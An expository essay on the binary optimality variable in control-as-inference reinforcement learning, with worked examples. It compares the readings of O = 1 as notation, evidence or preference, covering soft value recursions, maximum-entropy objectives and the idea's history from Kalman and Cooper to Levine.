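# The optimality variable in control as inference: evidence, notation or preference

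## How an optimality variable turns control into inference

Control as inference treats choosing an agent's actions as a problem in probability. It starts with a model of how states and actions follow one another over time and adds a binary variable, O, to each step. O = 1 is read as "this step was optimal", and its probability increases with the reward of that step. Assuming that O = 1 at every step, the method then uses the ordinary rules of probability to compute how likely the agent was to have taken each action. Those probabilities become the agent's policy. The method is common in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Recent papers usually cite the form given in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018).

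Suppose a robot arm is at rest in front of a cup. Before the arm moves, its planning program is given the value O = 1 for each of the next twenty steps, as if every step had already been observed and judged optimal. The program computes which movements would best explain those values, and the arm then makes them. No sensor measures O. Planners of roughly this kind exist. In *Sampling-Based Control via Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport* (2026), a binary variable marks whether a sequence of controls is optimal, and the planner approximately samples from the distribution of control sequences given that the variable equals 1. The calculation works, but it is much less clear what kind of statement "O = 1" is, since nobody has observed O.

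### Acting and inferring

*Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the standard parts of a control problem with a rocket that has to reach a target in a fixed time without wasting fuel. The state s is the rocket's position, velocity and remaining fuel, which is everything about the rocket that matters for what happens next. The action a is the thrust. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward r(s, a) is a number that scores an action in a state. Burning fuel lowers it and arriving near the target raises it. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory τ is one complete run of states and actions from the first step to the last, step T. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

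Engineers often solve such problems backwards. The value of a state is the best total reward still obtainable from it. If engineers know the value of every state the rocket might occupy a moment from now, they can choose the present thrust by adding each thrust's immediate reward to the value of the state it leads to, then picking the thrust with the highest total. Repeating this step from the end of the flight to its start is called dynamic programming.

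Bayesian inference, by contrast, determines what to believe after an observation. Say a robot considers it equally likely that a door is open or shut. These probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 are the prior. Its sensor reports "open" with probability 0.9 when the door is open and 0.3 when it is shut, and these two numbers are the likelihoods of the report. When the sensor reports "open", the robot multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.45 and 0.15, and divides by their sum, 0.60. The results, 0.75 for open and 0.25 for shut, are the posterior. The sum is the probability that the robot should have given to the report "open" before receiving it.

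When a problem has many unknowns, it helps to draw it as a graphical model. Each uncertain quantity gets a node, and arrows into a node show which quantities its probabilities depend on. For a robot that tracks its position from noisy readings, the model is a chain of hidden positions, one per moment, each with an arrow to the reading it produces. Standard algorithms take the readings as given and compute the posterior over the whole chain.

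In *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, Toussaint compares two uses of the same inference algorithms. In sensor processing, they compute a posterior over states, conditioned on observations. In action selection, they compute a posterior over actions. This posterior must also be conditioned on something, but a plan for the future has no observations yet, so it is conditioned on the optimality variable O.

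### The variable and its likelihood

Levine begins with a graphical model that contains only states and actions: each state and action have arrows to the next state. Such a model describes what can happen but has no notion of reward, so it cannot distinguish a good run from a bad one. Levine therefore hangs one extra node on each step, O_t, with arrows from s_t and a_t, and defines its likelihood as

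$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

He grants that this may look like a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by what follows from it. Multiply the probabilities along a whole trajectory and set every O_t to 1:

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

The factor p(a_t | s_t) is the action prior, the probability of each action before conditioning on O = 1. Levine assumes it is uniform, so it contributes the same constant to every trajectory and cancels when the distribution over trajectories is normalized.

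Assume also that the dynamics are deterministic: each action in each state has exactly one outcome. (When outcomes depend on chance, conditioning on O = 1 shifts the probabilities of those outcomes as well, and the result needs separate treatment.) Every dynamics factor is then 1 for a trajectory that the environment allows and 0 for one that it does not. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so for a fixed starting state and any feasible trajectory

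$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

The most probable trajectory is the one with the highest total reward, which is also the one an ordinary planner would look for. A trajectory whose total reward is 1 lower is about 2.7 times less probable, and one whose total is 10 lower is about 22,000 times less probable.

### What the construction assumes

A probability cannot exceed 1, so the definition only makes sense when rewards are zero or negative. A reward of 0 gives O = 1 probability 1, a reward of −1 gives 0.368, and a reward of +1 would give 2.718. If rewards have an upper bound, one can meet this condition by subtracting the largest reward from every reward, as Levine points out. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) includes the same correction in its definition, as a constant that keeps the likelihood at or below one. Over a fixed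 number of steps, the subtraction doesn't change the posterior, because it multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same factor, which cancels in normalisation. Levine also mentions that removing O from the model removes the restriction, which is the starting point for the view that O is only notation.

Assuming a uniform action prior also loses little generality. Adding the logarithm of a different prior to the reward, while keeping the uniform prior, gives the same posterior as using the different prior directly.

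Many versions include a temperature α, which divides the reward before the exponential:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)/\alpha).$$

Lowering α magnifies differences in reward, which gives reward more weight relative to the action prior. Levine notes that α adds no generality, since one could multiply the reward by 1/α instead. If an engineer restates the same losses in cents instead of euros and leaves α at 1, a reward of −1 becomes −100 and the policy changes. So the modelled probability that a step was optimal depends on the units of the reward.

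### Two actions, one step

The smallest example has one state, one step and two actions. The better action has reward 0, the worse one has reward −1, and each has a prior probability of 0.5.

| | Better action | Worse action | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | −1 | |
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Likelihood of O = 1 | 1 | 0.368 | |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.5 | 0.184 | 0.684 |
| Posterior at α = 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 |
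| Posterior at α = 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 1 |

The steps are the same as for the door. The sum 0.684 is p(O = 1), the probability that O = 1 before conditioning on it. Dividing each term by it gives a policy that takes the better action 73.1 per cent of the time and the worse one 26.9 per cent. At α = 0.1 the likelihood of the worse action falls to exp(−10), about 0.000045, and the policy gives that action almost no probability.

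The agent knows both rewards exactly, yet the model gives the worse action a 36.8 per cent chance of counting as "optimal", and the policy chooses it more than a quarter of the time. So O = 1 cannot mean "this was the best available action" in the ordinary sense. It behaves more like a passing grade that good actions receive more often than bad ones.

Lowering both rewards by 5, to −5 and −6, reduces p(O = 1) from 0.684 to about 0.005 but leaves the policy unchanged, because the policy depends on the rewards only through their difference. The policy also depends on the prior. If the prior puts 0.9 on the worse action and 0.1 on the better one, the better action's posterior is only 0.232 at α = 1, but 0.9996 at α = 0.1.

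### Backward messages and soft values

With many steps, listing every trajectory soon becomes impossible, so Levine uses the standard algorithm for chains. It passes numbers called messages from the last step back to the first. The message for a state and an action is the probability that O = 1 from now to the end, given that the agent is in that state and takes that action:

$$\beta_t(s_t, a_t) = p(O_{t:T} = 1 \mid s_t, a_t).$$

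The message for a state alone averages over the actions, weighted by the action prior:

$$\beta_t(s_t) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid s_t)\, \beta_t(s_t, a).$$

At the last step there is no future, and the message is just exp(r(s_T, a_T)). At earlier steps with deterministic dynamics, where the action leads to a known next state s_{t+1}, it is the likelihood of the present step times the message of that next state:

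$$\beta_t(s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))\, \beta_{t+1}(s_{t+1}).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the policy, with the messages as likelihoods:

$$p(a_t \mid s_t, O_{t:T} = 1) = p(a_t \mid s_t)\, \frac{\beta_t(s_t, a_t)}{\beta_t(s_t)}.$$

Levine omits the prior and writes this as proportional to the ratio of the two messages, because a uniform prior only contributes a constant. Including the prior gives the probability directly. In the two-action example, the ratio for the better action is 1/0.684, or 1.462, and multiplying by the prior of 1/2 gives 0.731. The formula leaves out the optimality variables of earlier steps because, once the present state is known, whether those steps were optimal doesn't affect what to do next.

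A two-step case shows how messages carry information about later rewards back to earlier choices. A robot stands at a fork. Going left has reward 0 and leads to a room where either of the two available actions has reward −2. Going right has reward −1 and leads to a room where either action has reward 0. The message from the left room is exp(−2), or 0.135, and the message from the right room is 1. Multiplying these by the likelihoods of the first step gives 0.135 for left and 0.368 for right, so the policy goes right with probability 0.731. The total rewards are −2 for left and −1 for right. They differ by 1, so the split is the same as before, but the action with the higher immediate reward now has the lower probability.

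Taking logarithms brings the whole procedure back to dynamic programming. Write Q(s, a) for log β(s, a) and V(s) for log β(s). With deterministic dynamics the recursion becomes

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}),$$

that is, immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, exactly as with the rocket. The difference lies in V. An ordinary value takes the best action in a state, whereas here

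$$V(s_t) = \log \sum_{a} p(a \mid s_t)\, \exp(Q(s_t, a)).$$

When one action is far ahead of the rest, this comes close to the maximum, apart from a constant that reflects the prior. When several are close, they all contribute. Hence the name "soft" values. (Levine's formula for V omits the prior. With two actions in every state, that raises V by log 2 for each step still to be taken, the present one included: by log 2 at the last step and by 2 log 2 at the fork. All actions in a state gain equally, so the policy stays the same.)

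The soft value is higher for a state with more good actions, even when the best action is no better. For example, one last-step state might have two actions with reward 0, and another might have two actions with rewards 0 and −1. An ordinary value function gives both states a value of 0, because the best action in each has reward 0. The soft value is 0 for the first state and log 0.684, or −0.380, for the second.

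### Reward plus entropy

A posterior policy that takes the worse action a quarter of the time does not maximise expected reward. To work out what it does maximise, Levine uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Take any policy π and compare the trajectories that it produces with the posterior over trajectories. Under deterministic dynamics π gives a feasible trajectory the probability ∏ π(a_t | s_t), and the posterior gives it exp(Σ r)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(Σ r) over all feasible trajectories. Writing out the divergence and rearranging yields

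$$E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t) + \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Big] = \log Z - D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{posterior}).$$

Here H is entropy, the average of −log π(a | s), which measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. It is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and log 2, or 0.693, for an even split between two actions. Because Z does not depend on π, the left side is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens when π is the posterior policy. So conditioning on O = 1 yields the policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy. If a temperature α is included, it multiplies the entropy, and as α approaches zero the solution approaches that of ordinary control.

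The two-action example shows this. Always taking the better action has an expected reward of 0 and an entropy of 0, so it scores 0. Choosing each action half the time scores −0.5 + 0.693 = 0.193. The posterior policy scores −0.269 + 0.582 = 0.313, which is log Z, the highest score any policy can reach.

For this reason researchers also call the method maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Levine illustrates it with a four-legged robot whose reward depends only on speed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning the robot learns to run in one arbitrary direction, whereas under the maximum-entropy objective the optimal policy is to run in all directions with equal probability.

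### Other choices of likelihood

The exponential likelihood is a choice, and recent authors justify it by the result it produces. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls it a modelling assumption chosen so that the posterior matches reinforcement learning with an entropy term. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Temporal Abstractions via Variational Homomorphisms in Option-Induced Abstract MDPs*, say it makes the value function easier to recover later.

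With the same rewards and prior, a different likelihood can give a different policy. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a study of exploration among options whose payoffs drift over time, uses a logistic curve, which maps any reward to a number between 0 and 1 and so needs no ceiling on rewards. In the two-action example, without discounting, the logistic curve gives likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.269 and a posterior of 0.650 for the better action, compared with 0.731 under the exponential. A straight line from the lowest reward to the highest gives likelihoods of 0 and 1, and so a posterior of 1 for the better action.

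The exponential is a good choice because rewards add up over time, while probabilities of separate events multiply. It makes the product of the step likelihoods depend only on the total reward. If the likelihood were a linear or logistic function of reward, the product would also depend on how the reward is spread over the steps, so two trajectories with equal totals can receive different posteriors.

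### Where the device came from

Levine traces the connection between control and inference to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating hidden states from noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, explain the match. A quadratic cost grows with the square of the distance from a target, just as the negative log-probability of a Gaussian sensor error grows with the square of the error. The cost can therefore be treated as a negative log-probability, and minimising it looks like estimating a state from readings that always fall on the target. They regard the optimality variable O as "merely a generalization" of this, which lets any cost serve as a log-likelihood.

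The binary variable has an older source in decision analysis. In *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, Cooper (1988) wanted to solve decision problems with software built only for inference. He replaced the node that held the values of outcomes with a binary node, whose probability of being true was the value rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In his worked example the values run from −3 to 7, so he adds 3 and divides by 10. The better action makes the node true with probability 0.51, and undoing the rescaling gives its expected value, 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1.

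Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, went further and conditioned on the utility node. They put a uniform prior on the decisions and entered the node as "observed" (the quotation marks are theirs) with the value 1. They proved that the most probable decision, given this observation, is the one with the highest expected utility. The proof takes one line of Bayes' rule: with a uniform prior, the posterior of a decision is proportional to the probability of utility 1 given that decision, which is its expected utility. Their example is whether to take an umbrella to work after hearing a forecast. This construction has every part of Levine's except the exponential and the sampling of actions from the posterior instead of taking the most probable one.

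Researchers in robotics and machine learning reached the idea in other ways. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables with their own priors and conditioned on reaching a goal state within a set number of steps, an event that one could in principle observe with a camera. Emanuel Todorov identified a class of control problems in which the equation for the value function computes backward messages. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, built on his work and used no optimality variable. They start from the system's uncontrolled behaviour, and the controller's penalty for departing from it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best controlled behaviour is then the uncontrolled one multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost. In one test, the task was to move a tower of four blocks to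 the opposite side of a ring with four positions. The solution moved the first block left or right with equal probability, since both directions are equally good.

Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) had already used the same likelihood as Levine in *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*. They define a binary "task variable" that equals 1 with probability exp(−ηC), where C is the cost and η corresponds to 1/α, and they condition on "artificial observations" that it equals 1 at every step. In his 2010 thesis, Brian Ziebart reached an equivalent model without the variable while developing a method for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. Levine's tutorial brought this work together and established the name and notation.

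Researchers still routinely use the optimality variable. Li and colleagues apply it to agents that learn reusable sequences of actions, and extend the method to the hidden reasoning steps of language models. *FLAG* (2026) begins its derivation of a new maximum-entropy method with the same binary variables and a temperature, and *Follow the Winners* (2026) lists particle-based planners and several policy-search algorithms as methods derived from the framework. Some recent work questions whether the inference formulation is worthwhile. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that modelling uncertainty about how good each action is can produce the policy update without posing reinforcement learning as inference.

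The literature offers three accounts of what O = 1 is. It may be notation, a symbol that brings the exponentiated reward into the formulas and could be deleted without changing any policy. It may be evidence, a fictitious observation that the agent updates on as it would on a sensor reading. Or it may be a preference, a statement of what the agent is to bring about, expressed as if it were something the agent had found out.

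## The case that the variable is only notation

If O is only notation, "O = 1" is not a claim about the world or the agent. The case for this view has four premises. First, deleting O changes no policy. Second, the method never uses the value O = 0. Third, an optimisation without any observation gives the same policy. Fourth, the probability that O = 1 has no fixed value, unlike the probability of a real event.

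### Deleting the variable

In the model so far, each arrow stands for a conditional probability, which is why exp(r) could not exceed 1. Graphical models also have an undirected form, in which groups of variables share factors. A factor assigns a non-negative number to each combination of its variables' values. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of its factors divided by the sum of these products over all assignments. A factor doesn't have to be a probability, so its values can exceed 1.

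Levine removes O in two steps. He first gives state, action and O a joint factor, which equals exp(r) when O = 1 and 0 when O = 0. Rewards can now be positive. In the two-action example, rewards of 1 and 0 produce factors of 2.718 and 1, and the better action gets 2.718/3.718, or 0.731, as it did with rewards of 0 and −1. He then drops O and attaches exp(r) directly to the state and action:

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \exp(r(s_t, a_t)).$$

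Conditioning on O = 1 gave exactly this distribution, with the probability that O = 1 at every step in place of Z. Levine calls the choice between the two models "simply a notational convenience" and keeps O because it makes the derivations clearer.

Halfway through this deletion, the model has a factor that is 0 whenever O = 0, so O = 1 has probability 1 before any conditioning. Conditioning on O = 1 therefore changes no probabilities, and the factor alone produces the effect attributed to conditioning.

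Levine credits the version without O to Ziebart, who used a conditional random field, a model that gives the probabilities of some variables, given others, as a normalised product of factors. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* explains how such models follow from the principle of maximum entropy. When a problem has many possible solutions, the principle is to choose the "least committed" distribution that satisfies the known constraints. If some variables are only background information, maximising the entropy of the rest given that background can produce a conditional random field, which needs no node for success or optimality.

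*Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2010) made much the same point before Levine's tutorial. It conditions on "task variables" that stand for achieving the objective, and notes that, once observed, they "only induce extra potentials" (factors) on the states and controls.

### The value that nobody conditions on

The planner for the robot arm receives O = 1 for all twenty steps on every run, whatever the arm is doing, so the value provides no information about the arm. A smoke alarm, by contrast, is informative because it might have stayed silent. Levine remarks that the factor for O = 0 doesn't matter, because the method always conditions on O = 1.

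Some variants do use O = 0. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* (2021) uses Bayes' rule to define an optimal policy, conditioned on O = 1, and a non-optimal policy, conditioned on O = 0. *DROP* (2024) trains a policy to move towards the optimal one and away from the non-optimal one.

One could still write these methods without O, using exp(r) as one set of weights and 1 − exp(r) as another. But the O = 0 policy depends on the constant added to the rewards only to keep exp(r) at or below 1. With rewards of 0 and −1, the better action always yields O = 1, so conditioning on O = 0 gives the worse action probability 1. If both rewards are 1 lower, that probability drops to 0.578, while the O = 1 policy stays the same. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) uses the same construction with long-run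 values in place of single rewards, and notes that the right constant is then "generally unknown".

### The same policy from an optimisation

Suppose an engineer wants high reward but also wants the agent to stay close to some default behaviour p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure how far a new distribution q departs from p:

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

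The Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from p is the average of the logarithm of q/p over outcomes drawn from q. Blumenthal and colleagues call it "excess surprise": how much more surprising draws from q are, on average, to someone who expected p than to someone who expected q. The divergence is infinite if some outcome is possible under q but impossible under p. It also isn't symmetric, since the divergence of the policy (0.731, 0.269) from an even split is 0.111, and that of the even split from the policy is 0.120.

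The engineer now chooses q to maximise expected reward minus α times the divergence:

$$J(q) = \sum_x q(x)\, r(x) - \alpha\, D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

To solve this, define a candidate distribution

$$q^*(x) = \frac{p(x) \exp(r(x)/\alpha)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x p(x) \exp(r(x)/\alpha).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = α[log q\*(x) − log p(x) + log Z]. After substituting this for r(x) in J, the terms in log p cancel, leaving

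$$J(q) = \alpha \log Z - \alpha\, D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q = q\*. So q\* is the unique maximizer, and it is proportional to p exp(r/α), the same distribution that Bayes' rule gave after conditioning on O = 1.

In the two-action example with α = 1, keeping the even prior scores −0.5, since its expected reward is −0.5 and it has no penalty. Always taking the better action scores −0.693, because its reward is 0 and its penalty is log 2. The posterior policy has an expected reward of −0.269 and a penalty of 0.111, so it scores −0.380, which is log 0.684. With an even prior, the penalty is log 2 minus the policy's entropy, so the score is the reward-plus-entropy objective minus the constant log 2.

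Here x can also be a whole trajectory and r its total reward. Blumenthal and colleagues carry out this version. Their reference distribution comes from choosing actions uniformly at random, and the solution is that distribution multiplied by the exponential of total reward over α, then normalised. They don't need an optimality variable. (When outcomes depend on chance, there may be no policy that produces this distribution, because a policy controls only the actions.)

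Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, also characterise planning by what it optimises. They find that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, such as computing the probabilities of individual variables or finding the single most probable assignment. Each calculation solves an optimisation problem with its own weights on the entropy terms, and planning's weights match none of the usual types of inference. On this account, one can define planning exactly without mentioning an observation.

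*Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) stresses that the condition O = 1 defines the optimal policy, rather than a cost function that the policy minimises. But the posterior in the same derivation contains the exponential of minus the cost. The costs make one task's policy different from another's, since "O = 1" looks the same in every task.

### A probability with no fixed value

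Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the two-action example makes them −1 and −2. The likelihoods of O = 1 fall to 0.368 and 0.135, and p(O = 1) falls from 0.684 to 0.252. The posterior for the better action is 0.184/0.252, which is still 0.731. The agent therefore chooses each action with the same probability as before, although "optimal" behaviour is much less likely under the model.

The same happens over any fixed number of steps T, since subtracting c at each step multiplies every trajectory's weight by the same factor, exp(−cT/α). *What Information Buys in Active Inference* explains that in dynamic programming the constant shifts all the values at a given step by the same amount, so it can't favour one action over another.

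*Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) defines the method's overall goal as maximising the probability of optimality. Subtracting 1 from the reward in a one-step problem at α = 1 multiplies that probability by 0.368 for every policy, so their ranking stays the same. A policy's probability alone therefore does not measure how well it performs.

Rawat writes that one can shift any bounded reward in this way without changing the optimal policy, but this may not hold if the agent can end an episode early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that, in ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks with a fixed horizon and tasks that never end meet this condition. Episodic tasks often don't, and in those a constant penalty per step favors shorter episodes and a constant bonus favors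 longer ones.

Suppose an agent can stop now for a reward of −1, or continue for a reward of 0 now and −0.5 at a second and final step. The prior gives both choices equal probability, α is 1, and the second step offers only one action.

| Change to the rewards | Stop: rewards | Go on: rewards | p(O = 1) | Probability of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0, −0.5 | 0.487 | 0.622 |
| Subtract 1 from every reward | −2 | −1, −1.5 | 0.109 | 0.378 |
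| Add a zero-reward step after stopping, then subtract 1 from every reward | −2, −1 | −1, −1.5 | 0.066 | 0.622 |
| Subtract 1 from the first reward only | −2 | −1, −0.5 | 0.179 | 0.622 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the choice, because it lowers the total reward for going on by 2 and for stopping by only 1. The extra step in the third row makes the two trajectories equally long. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar method, in which the agent stays in a final state after termination and each further step has reward 0. In the example, this method preserves the policy only if the constant is subtracted in that final state too.

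When episodes vary in length, an engineer has to be careful about where to subtract a constant, but p(O = 1) is no better determined than before. Every trajectory has a first step, so subtracting 1 only at that step lowers all the totals equally. p(O = 1) then falls from 0.487 to 0.179, while the policy stays the same.

### Authors who take this view

Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, starts from the ordinary control objective and observes that there is "nothing there to be inferred". To turn it into an inference problem, he adds the optimality variables, which he calls dummy variables. He describes their exponential likelihood as a "mathematical trick" that makes the log-likelihood of optimality equal to the reward. Maximising reward then has the form of maximum likelihood estimation, the standard way to fit a model to data.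 *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) is more critical and objects to how the method handles the agent's own uncertainty.

Rawat tells economists that the inference in control as inference is "computation, not statistical inference". A statistician uses data to learn about something unknown, whereas the planner already has the dynamics, the rewards and the action prior, and works out what they imply. Rawat compares the framework to random utility in econometrics, which adds a random term to the value of each option to obtain choice probabilities. He regards both as mathematical languages that show how different problems are connected.

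This also explains why researchers keep a variable that they could delete. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists two benefits of the inference formulation. An agent can learn from data collected by a different policy without the usual reweighting, which can make estimates very noisy. Researchers can also apply the many existing methods for probabilistic models. Both are good reasons to use the notation, even if nobody learned that O = 1.

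### The same argument applied to a sensor

The robot's door sensor is a problem for all four premises. It reported "open" with probability 0.9 when the door was open and 0.3 when it was shut. Dividing both numbers by 3 leaves the posterior for "open" at 0.75 but lowers the probability of the report from 0.60 to 0.20. Every Bayesian posterior depends on the likelihoods only through their ratios. If that were enough to make the variable O only notation, sensor readings would be only notation too.

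The other premises also hold for the sensor. Once it has reported "open", we can delete its node and keep 0.9 and 0.3 as factors. The probabilities of the report "shut" are no longer needed. The posterior of 0.75 and 0.25 maximises the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior, which is the optimisation above with α = 1 and the log-likelihood in place of the reward. Blumenthal and colleagues note that the exponential factor in such a solution acts as an unnormalised likelihood. So the four premises, as stated, don't distinguish O from ordinary evidence.

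A defender of the notation view has to add that the likelihoods for O, unlike those for a sensor, cannot be checked by counting. An engineer can put the robot in front of 1,000 open doors and 1,000 shut ones and count the reports of "open". Counts near 900 and 300 would support a ratio of 3 to 1, and would also rule out 0.3 and 0.1 as the likelihoods, which have the same ratio. For O, the ratio between the likelihoods of the two actions is 2.7 at α = 1 and about 22,000 at α = 0.1, and no count could show that either is wrong. The shape of the likelihood is not fixed either. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning by Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence Optimization* uses the exponential but accepts any monotonic function with values between 0 and 1.

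Blumenthal and colleagues make a similar distinction within maximum-entropy methods. Suppose someone has measured the average of some quantity and wants to find, among the distributions with that average, the one closest to a reference distribution. The solution is again the reference multiplied by an exponential, and the measured average determines the coefficient in the exponent. In the two-action example, a measured average reward of −0.269 gives a coefficient of 1, and an average of −0.1 gives log 9, or about 2.2. Sanov's theorem supports this choice by showing that, among the distributions that fit the measurement, this is the one that a large sample from the reference is most likely to resemble.

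In control, by contrast, the designer supplies the reward and the temperature, and the average reward is calculated from them. Blumenthal and colleagues therefore call maximum entropy a "postulate" of this kind of reinforcement learning, with no principle like Sanov's theorem to justify it.

This addition makes the argument much stronger but limits it to variables whose probabilities come from a reward that somebody chose. If O instead recorded whether a camera saw the robot reach its goal, an engineer could count successes, and the likelihoods would be as testable as the door sensor's.

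### What deletion leaves behind

The other objection is that deleting O leaves exp(r) in place. In the two-action example, removing the node but keeping the factor exp(r) leaves the policy at 73.1 and 26.9 per cent. Removing the factor as well returns the agent to its prior of 50 per cent for each action. So the factor makes the agent favour the better action, and its meaning still needs an explanation. Similarly, in the door example, removing the sensor's node leaves 0.9 and 0.3 as weights in a formula, but they are still facts about how the sensor behaves.

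A defender can reply that the optimisation explains the factor. It does explain the exponential form, which follows from using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty. But the optimisation starts from a reward that somebody wants the agent to maximise. If the factor gets its meaning from that aim, O = 1 is shorthand for something about what the agent is meant to achieve, which is close to the view that the variable encodes a preference.

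One could instead treat the factor as a summary of measured behaviour, as in models that infer people's goals from their actions. In those models, data on people's choices constrain the weights. A planner choosing a robot's next action has no such data about that choice.

The notation view is well supported for the symbol and for the number p(O = 1), since any effect either has on the policy could be obtained without it. It is weaker for the factor, which Levine's tutorial describes in more than one way. After calling the choice of model a notational convenience, he derives the reward-plus-entropy objective a second time, as a lower bound on the log-probability that O = 1 at every step, and there he calls those values of O "our evidence".

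## The case that it is evidence

Levine's phrase "our evidence" fits his diagram of the model. The optimality variables are attached to the chain of states and actions where a model that tracks a robot's position would have sensor readings, and he writes that they "correspond to observations". Taken literally, this means the agent has found out that O = 1, and the policy is what it then concludes about its own actions.

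### What evidence requires

The door sensor's report is evidence because it meets two conditions. First, the robot received the report, and so learned that the sensor reported "open", rather than only imagining a report. Second, the report's likelihoods, 0.9 and 0.3, describe how the door and the sensor together produce reports. If they didn't, the robot could learn nothing about the door from the report, whatever numbers an engineer assigned to it.

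In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) condition on O alongside an ordinary observation, o. Their agent cannot see the state directly, so it needs the posterior p(s, a | o, O). The likelihood of o is part of the agent's model of its surroundings, and the agent can learn it from experience. The likelihood of O is exp(r). They describe this posterior as "given the belief that the agent will observe itself being optimal", so the agent has not yet observed O and only believes that it will.

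That belief is too confident given the model's own probabilities. In the two-action example, the probability that O = 1 under the policy that conditioning gives is 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 0.368, or 0.830. An agent would be right to be certain of observing O = 1 only if it always took the better action, and under this policy it does so with probability 0.731.

### Learning, supposing and intervening

Perhaps the agent only supposes that O = 1. *Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) treats supposing as provisional belief revision, in which a person temporarily accepts a claim as true and adjusts other opinions to fit. The paper uses the Kennedy assassination to distinguish two ways of doing this. If we suppose that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, since Kennedy was certainly shot. If we suppose instead that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy,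 we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

The first supposition is indicative: one considers what one would believe on learning the claim. The standard rule for this is Bayesian conditioning. The second is subjunctive: one considers how things would be if something had made the claim true. One standard rule for this is imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world where the claim is false to the most similar world where it is true.

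Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski (2026), in *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning*, connect this distinction to cause and effect. They treat an indicatively supposed claim as observed and a subjunctively supposed one as brought about by an intervention. To model an intervention, they delete the arrows into a variable and then set its value. Their example is a fire alarm in an office, where fire makes an alarm more likely and an alarm usually leads to an evacuation.

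| Probability of | Before supposing | Alarm as if observed | Alarm as if brought about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Heat in the building | 0.055 | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| Evacuation | 0.160 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

Observing the alarm makes a fire more likely. Setting it off by hand doesn't, but people leave the building all the same.

The optimality variable O has arrows coming in from the state and the action and none going out. Deleting those arrows and setting O to 1 therefore changes nothing else in the model, and each action in the two-action example keeps its probability of 50 per cent. Only indicative supposition, which means conditioning on O = 1, gives 73.1 per cent. So in control as inference, one reasons backwards from O to the action, as one reasons from an alarm to a fire.

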